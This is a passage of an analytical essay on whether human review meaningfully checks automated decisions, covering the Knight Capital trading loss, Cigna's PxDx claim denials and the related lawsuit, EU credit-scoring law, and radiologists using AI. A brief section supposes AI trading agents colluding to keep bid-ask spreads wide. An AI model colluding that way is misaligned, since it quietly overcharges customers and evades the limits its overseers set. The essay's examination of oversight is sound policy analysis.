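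After the opening, the router sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares, at an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The loss took it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and the firm merged with a competitor the following July.

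Knight had people on the loop, and at the opening senior staff saw positions piling up in an account that normally held trades the system couldn't match to an order. But the monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't tell where these came from. The technology team had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

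So people were slower than events only after 9:30. Before then, a second technician would have had days to compare the eight servers, and anyone reading the emails had almost an hour and a half to act.

### Limits set in advance

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already applied to Knight. The rule requires a broker to have automatic controls that block certain orders before they reach an exchange. These include orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without these checks. The SEC cited an estimate that this "naked" access accounted for 38% of US share volume.

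The SEC used a simple calculation to argue for checking orders before they are sent rather than after. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share, and staff need two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Exchanges have their own limits, which apply whatever the broker does. Within two weeks of the flash crash, the SEC chair described plans to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far. By that June, one such pause had stopped trading in the Washington Post Company after an order-entry error. These pauses came only after a bad trade, but the price bands that US exchanges have used since 2013 prevent such trades. For most large companies' shares, during most of the day, the bands block any trade more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the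 band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The market-wide halts are now easier to trigger than in 2010. All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, but neither halt applies late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. Finally, a kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Since 2018, European Union rules have required algorithmic trading firms to have one.

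People chose all these numbers. A broker's risk managers can spend weeks deciding how much the firm may have at stake, and regulators can spend months debating whether a price band should be 5% or 10%. Choosing a limit means weighing the legitimate trades it would block against the damage it would let through, and software can't make that judgment just by being fast. The market access rule also requires brokers to review their controls every year and their chief executives to certify that the controls comply.

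Having enough time doesn't guarantee a good review, however. Review of rules instead of orders can also be nominal, as it was at Knight. The firm's compliance department concluded that its controls satisfied the rule, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

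### Failures nobody foresaw

One objection to preset limits is that people set them for the failures they can imagine. Knight, for example, limited order prices to within 9.5% of the market price, but the limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212 orders. The previous October, one of its trading desks had mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems might send bad orders for other reasons.

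A limit can apply to the damage instead of the cause. A firm can cap its total exposure without foreseeing a forgotten function on an eighth server. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. Knight accumulated $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second, and at that average pace would have reached the limit in about one second. A simple comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it would also have caught the fault.

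The reply seems right for a runaway program at one firm. It is less convincing for the flash crash, where many firms' orders combined to cause the damage and each firm could have stayed within its own limits. Price bands and halts deal with that case because they too work without anyone diagnosing the cause, but they stop everyone's trading and depend on an exchange that can impose them. In a contribution to the European Central Bank's annual forum, Adrian (2026) warned that AI may bring fast automated trading to private and fragmented markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well.

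### Trading by AI agents

The router at Knight and the selling program of 2010 followed rules that people had written. Regulators are now considering AI agents that could devise their own strategies. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed them at the same forum in June 2026 in her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do "is unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. She also said that firms were using autonomous AI in trading only for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

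Her main concern about markets was that agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and all sell at once. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features of agents cause this. They are also considering whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere. The Bank had raised the same worry about herding in April 2025, although PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* notes that AI could also reduce herding if it gave firms better risk management and more varied strategies.

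The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, found that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. That assessment covers the whole financial system, not just trading.

A cap on a firm's exposure works the same way whether a fixed rule or an AI model produced the order, so agents probably don't make another failure like Knight's much harder to stop. Many agents trading at once are a harder problem, and some of the harm they could do might not trip a limit. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). If agents learned to keep the gap between buying and selling prices wide, customers would pay a little more on every trade, and price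 bands wouldn't stop it because the price wouldn't have jumped.

### What happened to the traders

Goldman Sachs's New York desk for trading US shares on behalf of large clients employed 600 traders in 2000. MIT Technology Review reported in 2017 that only two were left, with 200 computer engineers supporting the programs that did the rest of the work. This is close to what Ford forecast for analysts, and it happened without anyone having to check the programs' orders one by one.

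That was only one desk, though, and shares are among the easiest assets to trade by machine because they are standardized and change hands on electronic exchanges. The wider occupation grew over much of the same period, from about 312,000 securities, commodities and financial services sales agents in 2010 to about 442,000 in 2018, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The category combines traders with brokers, investment bankers and sales staff, so the number of traders could have fallen sharply while the total rose, but automated trading does not appear to have emptied the industry.

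Some of the new work is writing and testing trading programs. Some is controlling them, by choosing limits, checking that the limits block orders, reviewing new code before it goes live and deciding when to disconnect a system. Knight's settlement required it to hire an independent consultant to examine these controls. Probably few of the 598 traders no longer on Goldman's desk were qualified for such jobs, and even if all 200 engineers had come from among them, about 400 would still have had to find other work.

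## Insurance claims and credit scores

A health insurer has much more time to make a decision than a share trader. When a claim arrives, the patient has often already had the test or treatment, and the insurer only has to decide whether to pay. If human review of claims fails, the likely cause is the number of claims or the cost of checking them.

### How Cigna's PxDx works

US health plans generally don't pay for care that isn't "medically necessary", and many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on that ground. Cigna, whose plans cover about 18 million people, handles some of these refusals with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system in a March 2023 investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former staff.

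Each claim carries one code for the patient's diagnosis and another for the test or procedure. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it thinks justify each procedure, and software compares the claim with the list. If the codes match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial and adds it to a batch for a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. The doctor signs the whole batch electronically, and each patient gets a letter with the doctor's name on it. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and that fifty claims took about ten seconds.

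The software is very simple. It looks up codes in a list, and Cigna has used it for more than a decade.

PxDx was valuable to Cigna because it made denials cheap. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director then reviews it, which former executives said can cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so it was cheaper to pay for an inexpensive test than to deny it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It was then paying every claim for this test without review. Staff estimated that PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test. The estimated savings were roughly $135 per denial, less than a conventional review would have cost, so the plan made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on each denial.

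### The time per claim

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to documents ProPublica saw. At that rate, the denials took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 78 doctors over the two months.

Five minutes is an assumption. Even if a doctor didn't open the patient's file and just compared the two codes with Cigna's policy, which might take 15 seconds, the total would be 1,250 hours.

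Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials supports much the same conclusion. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. If she worked 160 hours that month, all on PxDx, she had less than ten seconds per claim. ProPublica took the count from a Cigna spreadsheet that tracked how many cases each doctor handled, and former Cigna doctors said the figures were total denials. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about them.

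This looks like nominal review. Cigna had been paying many of these claims unread, and PxDx let it refuse them unread instead, so the cause wasn't that doctors who had once checked the claims properly became overloaded. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each rejection manually would have meant hiring many more medical directors. PxDx therefore replaced doctors whom Cigna would have had to hire, and there is no sign that existing doctors lost their jobs because of it. Cigna is still looking for savings of this kind. *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company announced a $3 billion productivity plan that includes automating processes and making employees more efficient.

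### Patients as reviewers

Patients can appeal, and someone may then examine the denial properly, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand without anyone having looked at the patient's records. Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that it makes financial sense for an insurer to deny everything and see what comes back.

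Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of those who appealed. He had bone pain, his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

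The case suggests that more review time would not be enough. The second doctor's letter referred to van Terheyden's records, so van Terheyden had apparently received something closer to an ordinary review, but the result was no better. The outside reviewer had no stake in the answer, which may have mattered more than the time spent on the review.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". After patients sued, it gave a fuller defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their cases. Cigna said it had designed PxDx to speed up the approval of covered services. It said that when a claim doesn't fit the policy, a medical director looks at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and may then approve the denial. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate.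 It added that its letters explain the reason for a denial and how to appeal, and that patients who used in-network doctors usually shouldn't have been billed for the refused amount.

In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and said it used the process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments.

The strongest point in this defence is that the question is narrow. If a plan covers a test only for certain conditions, and the claim lists none of them, a doctor who spends five minutes on it may have nothing to add. Software is also less likely than a tired person to misread a code. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims, but they don't use that system to refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna's letters announced refusals on medical grounds. Whether a patient with bone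 pain needs a vitamin D test depends on facts that a pair of codes may leave out.

Cigna's account of its doctors' work also conflicts with Muney's statement to ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. Cigna's lawyers supported their case by quoting the same article's statement that PxDx simply let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. The article attributes that view to Muney.

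### The ruling of March 2025

The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California granted part of Cigna's request to dismiss it and denied the rest in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

Drozd dismissed all six patients' claims for benefits they said Cigna owed them, because none had identified a term in their plan that covered the treatment. He also found that three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, couldn't challenge PxDx because Cigna's uncontradicted evidence showed that the system never handled their insurance claims.

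Two kinds of claim survived. The first concerns the plans' promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Drozd found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plans. The second concerns a California law that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that at an average of 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

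At this stage a judge assumes that the patients' account is true and asks whether it would amount to a legal claim, without deciding who is right, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) points out. Drozd didn't find that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim or that any particular denial was wrong. He also didn't say how much time per claim would have been enough.

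The case has moved slowly since. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The lawyers are using software to help sort them. The two sides asked the judge to set 29 October as the date for the patients to request a class action, which would let them represent everyone in the same position. The last argument on that request would be due in March 2027, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

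A similar suit in Minnesota concerns UnitedHealth's nH Predict, an algorithm for predicting how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, says that the plaintiffs have already overcome one serious attempt to stop the case and that UnitedHealth has had to hand over internal records. The plaintiffs' often-repeated claim of a 90% error rate is based on denials that patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is a poor estimate of the error rate across all denials.

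### What US law requires of the reviewer

California's rule that a clinician must decide medical necessity is older than the current concern about AI. In 2024 the state passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which deals with software directly and took effect in January 2025. It covers artificial intelligence, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that a system like PxDx is only a list. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician has to make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

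Several other states have passed similar laws. In January 2026, Medicare began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) for a short list of services, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. The software can help approve a request, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse one.

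| Rule | Who may refuse | What the rule requires of the review |
|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2025 | A physician or other competent licensed clinician | Consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
| Texas, from September 2025 | A person, because software may not make a refusal even in part | The ban on automated refusals adds no description of the review |
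| Arizona, from July 2026 | The insurer's medical director | Review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment |
| Medicare's WISeR trial, from January 2026 | A licensed clinician | Apply Medicare's coverage rules to the request |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. California's comes closest to setting a minimum for what a review must include, because it requires doctors to consider the patient's history, which they can't do without opening the record. Arizona requires individual review, which seems to rule out signing in batches. A clinician who opens each file and agrees with the software after a few seconds might still formally satisfy either rule, and a patient would find it hard to prove otherwise.

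A legal minimum review time is problematic because some refusals are simple and a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. Regulators would learn more by asking insurers how many refusals each reviewer signed and how many hours the reviewer worked. Cigna already kept a monthly count of each doctor's refusals. Dividing hours by refusals can show that a reviewer had too little time to review the claims well, as it does for 60,000 denials in a month, though it wouldn't prove that the reviews were good.

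The Medicare trial gives companies an incentive similar to Cigna's. They receive a share of the money that Medicare saves, adjusted for quality, so they earn more when they refuse requests. They also employ or hire the clinicians who confirm the refusals. Medicare says it will audit the companies.

State laws have another gap, because federal law generally exempts employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves from state insurance rules, even when an insurer such as Cigna administers the plan. Roughly two-thirds of American workers with employer health coverage are in such plans. A promise in the plan that a doctor will decide may protect them more than the state law does.

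### Credit scores and Article 22

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay. A credit agency takes records of past borrowers, such as missed payments and existing debts, and fits a statistical model that turns them into a probability or a number of points. A lender then chooses a cutoff. Suppose that it earns €500 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €9,500 on one that she doesn't. If *p* is the probability of default, it breaks even when

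*500 × (1 − p) = 9,500 × p*

which gives *p* = 5%. The lender can refuse everyone above 5%, and software can apply that rule in a fraction of a second.

People can spend weeks deciding on a credit score cutoff, as they can with trading limits, even though nobody has time to study each decision. But unlike a trading limit, which blocks an order, the cutoff turns down a particular person, who may have a good explanation for a missed payment.

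European law gives that person some protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An online refusal of credit is one of the regulation's own examples. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions, with three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if

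- it needs to do so to enter into or carry out a contract with the person;
- EU or national law allows it and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. So Article 22 often permits the automated decision and provides for a human check afterwards.

Reviewing only the refusals that applicants contest makes the workload manageable. Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 applications a week and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours a week. If 5% of the applicants contest the result, the share Cigna estimated for its own patients, the reviews take 50 hours. The lender has time to do them well, but the other 1,900 people depend entirely on the score, and some may not know that they could object.

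The bigger weakness of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer has to approve the software's recommendation, the lender can say that a person made the decision and that the article doesn't apply. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think that the great majority of AI systems probably fall outside the "solely automated" category, and they worry about how little protection people have in those cases. Such a rule gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer, whose signature removes duties that full automation would bring.

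Guidance that Europe's data protection authorities finalized in 2018 says human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under that test, an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it doesn't take the decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR. A regulator would still have to find out whether the officer reads the recommendations.

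### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores and sells them to banks, which decide whether to lend. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only the banks made decisions.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with a low score.

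The judges were worried that the applicant could be left without an explanation of her score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, she could ask the bank to explain it, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to tell her. Treating the score as the decision puts the duties on SCHUFA, which can fulfil them.

Under the judgment, having a bank employee at the end of the process doesn't necessarily make the process human. The test is how much the score influences the result. This is better than asking whether somebody signed, but the court didn't say how much influence "strongly" requires. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but usually not decisive on its own.

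One could check such a claim by counting how often a bank lends to people below its usual cutoff. If staff approve 200 of every 1,000 such applicants, they are using other information. If they approve two, they are probably just following the score. A low count isn't conclusive, because careful staff might examine every file and still agree with a good score nearly every time. As with Watson and the tumour boards, the rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether people or the system made the judgement.

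The court also didn't ban credit scoring. The exceptions in Article 22 still apply. The court expressed serious doubts about the German provision but left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers the system's design and the people who oversee it. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for judging whether individuals are creditworthy and for pricing life and health insurance.

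The developer has to build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where it is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves strangely;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
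- stop the system.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system, such as a bank, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These requirements are sensible, and they do more than the American rules to address the risk that a person is present but fails to notice an error. But Article 14 mostly requires that people be *able* to oversee the system. It doesn't limit how many cases a reviewer handles or set the share of errors a reviewer must catch. A developer could provide a clear explanation and a large override button, and a bank could still give its staff only eight seconds per application. A regulator might argue that this breaks the bank's duty to support its overseers, though the Act doesn't say so explicitly. Article 14 sets a number of reviewers only for the remote identification of individuals by features such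 as their faces, where two people must usually confirm a match separately.

None of this applies to credit scoring yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July. As the law firm Steptoe explains, it postpones Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Those sections contain Article 14 and the duties of organisations that use the systems. Even then, the Act generally won't cover a private lender's existing system unless its design later changes significantly. Until December 2027, people who want to challenge a credit score in the EU will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

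### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made only by software, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

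Green first argues that all three approaches assume that people can oversee algorithms, although the research suggests that they mostly can't. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations and training haven't solved the problem. He also argues that a government that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will make the final decision. The promise makes the system look acceptable, and when something goes wrong, the official gets the blame instead of the people who bought or built it. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green writes that oversight policies let agencies "adopt flawed algorithms and to shirk accountability for any harms that result".

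Green was writing about governments, but his argument fits Cigna's letters well. The requirement for a doctor led doctors to sign the denials without reviewing the claims. A patient who reads that a named doctor found a test unnecessary will probably assume that the doctor considered it. A letter saying that software had not found the diagnosis on a list would have been more accurate and easier to dispute.

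The same case gives a good reason to keep the requirement. The patients' surviving claims exist because their plans and California law said that a clinician would decide. Without those words, Cigna could have openly let the software refuse insurance claims, and Drozd would have had no promise to compare with the 1.2 seconds. A rule that companies evade can still give people a way to hold them to account, though this case has gone on for more than three years without a trial.

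Cost also suggests enforcing the rule rather than abolishing it. Before PxDx, Cigna paid for cheap tests because a proper refusal cost more than the test, so the rule protected those patients even though no doctor looked at their claims. It stopped protecting them when a signature became almost free, and abolishing it would keep refusals cheap. The protection also costs money. Muney argued that refusing unneeded care holds down costs for everyone, and some of the claims Cigna used to pay were presumably for tests that did the patient no good.

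A person can also obtain information that a score can't capture. A borrower may have missed payments because her bank made an error or because she was in hospital, and a person can hear her explanation and check it. This is a reason to offer a proper appeal, but it gives little support to a rule that a hurried reviewer must check every decision before it is made.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before the public can review and approve the plan. He doesn't propose to remove the people and leave the algorithms running. His test seems right to me for insurers and lenders too, but rules that require a responsible person should stay in force while these companies gather the evidence.

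An insurer could collect the evidence simply by adding a few hundred wrongly marked claims to its doctors' batches and counting how many the doctors catch. At 1.2 seconds per claim, they would probably catch very few.

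## Doctors checking AI diagnoses

Radiologists look at the scans they report on, whereas Cigna's doctors barely looked at the claims they signed. Medical diagnosis is therefore a better place to find out whether a human check improves a machine's decision. The evidence ranges from a trial with more than 100,000 women to experiments with a few dozen doctors.

Most medical trials compare doctors who use software with unaided doctors, but not with the software alone. A doctor may do better with software than without it and still do worse than the software would have done alone.

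### How the MASAI trial divided the reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. This takes a lot of work, almost all of it on scans of women who don't have cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether software could safely reduce the work. It enrolled women in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022 and randomly split them into two groups.

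*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, compares two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images if the score was 9 or less, and two read them if it was 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more, and the radiologists looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. For every examination, a radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

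Lång and colleagues deliberately let the radiologists see the risk score while reading the images. They expected a high score to make the radiologists more suspicious and a low score to make them less so, reducing both missed cancers and false alarms. In effect, they tried to use automation bias instead of removing it.

### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the follow-up, which counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

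| | Software and one or two readers | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with about the same rate of false alarms. The trial didn't time the readings, so Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds. At that pace, the software saved about 970 hours over the trial, roughly six months' work for one person.

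The follow-up results are reassuring but less impressive than some of the publicity suggests. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), ecancer's copy of The Lancet's press release, reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the reduction could easily be chance. The researchers had aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so.

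In the table, the group with software had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have come to light within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been much closer to 76. Some would probably have appeared later, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, that the trial didn't set out to measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

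### Did the radiologists improve on the software?

MASAI had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't settle this. But Lång and colleagues published a breakdown by risk score for the first 40,000 women in the software group, which gives some idea of what the radiologists contributed.

The software gave the top score of 10 to 2,875 examinations. The radiologists recalled 416 of these women, of whom 208 had cancer. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have sent nearly seven times as many women for further tests. The radiologists were also told to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false, yet they recalled only 189 of the 490 examinations with that flag. Some of the women they cleared may have had cancer, but their review was clearly more than nominal.

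Radiologists added far less by reading the low-risk scans. Screening found six cancers among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. At 50 examinations an hour, reading them all would take about 600 hours, or 100 hours for each cancer. A health service that can't find enough radiologists will be tempted to leave these scans to the software. Jessie Gommers said the study doesn't support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. That is true, but it also means the trial didn't test whether the low-risk scans needed a radiologist.

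Some medical software already works without a specialist's check. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist reviewing the images at the clinic. The system detected the disease in 87.2% of the patients who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't.

### How radiologists weigh a prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, made the comparison that MASAI left out. They asked 180 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. For each case, a radiologist saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, an AI system's predictions, or both. The predictions were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of a particular abnormality. The researchers treated the judgment of a panel of chest specialists as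 the right answer.

The software alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Confident predictions helped, but uncertain ones made accuracy worse. The radiologists also took slightly longer with the predictions, presumably because they had more to consider. The clinical history, which the software didn't have, did make them more accurate.

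Agarwal and colleagues traced the disappointing result to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence. The radiologists gave the software's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, which they were not. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow, thinks pneumonia is likely, and then learns that the software also predicts it. If the prediction is based on the same shadow, she learns much less from it than if it were based on something she hadn't seen.

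The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually assign a case to either the software or a radiologist, and seldom to a radiologist using the software. The software would then read many scans without human review. This would also save time, whereas having radiologists review every prediction took extra time and brought no benefit on average.

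MASAI got a better result with a different design. Its software mainly decided how much human attention each scan received, and it marked specific places on the image. Sánchez hypothesizes that this kind of advice is easier to use because a doctor can check it just by looking at the marked spot. The studies also differ in other ways. Most obviously, MASAI compared radiologists using software with radiologists alone, which is an easier standard to beat than the software alone.

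### When the advice is wrong

Agarwal's radiologists trusted the software too little. In other experiments, doctors have trusted it far too much.

In an experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46%.

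These numbers are a poor guide to real screening, because a hospital would soon stop using software that got 30% of its ratings wrong, and nobody's health depended on the answers in the experiment. But the experiment shows that expertise only partly protects doctors from deferring to wrong ratings. The run of ten correct answers may explain why these radiologists deferred so much more than those in Agarwal's study.

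Doctors can also be misled when AI fails to flag a problem. In another study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the software failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. Mosier and colleagues call this an omission error, and it is the main danger in giving low-scoring mammograms to one reader who knows the score. MASAI's interval cancers suggest that it did little harm in that trial, at least among fairly experienced radiologists in the first two years. Lång and colleagues themselves warned that people could rely on the software more once they regard it as safe.

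Part of the problem is that bad advice can mislead physicians whatever its source. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. In another trial, planted errors in a language model's suggestions misled physicians even after they had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested how time pressure affects experts' use of AI advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first by themselves and then with the option to revise after seeing the software's estimate. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a good estimate for a bad one.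 Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make it more serious, because experts in a hurry moved further towards the wrong advice.

Time pressure did some harm, but less than the claim about slow human review implies. However, the experiment was small, and its participants knew they were being studied. A radiologist at the end of a long list of scans may be less careful than they were.

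Working with AI may also gradually weaken the skills of the doctors who check it. Four Polish endoscopy centers introduced software that marks polyps during colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This looks like the loss of skill Bainbridge described, occurring in experienced doctors after only a few months. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out a change in the patients or in which cases doctors examined without the software, and Sánchez found no other direct study of the question.

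### Microsoft's simulated patients

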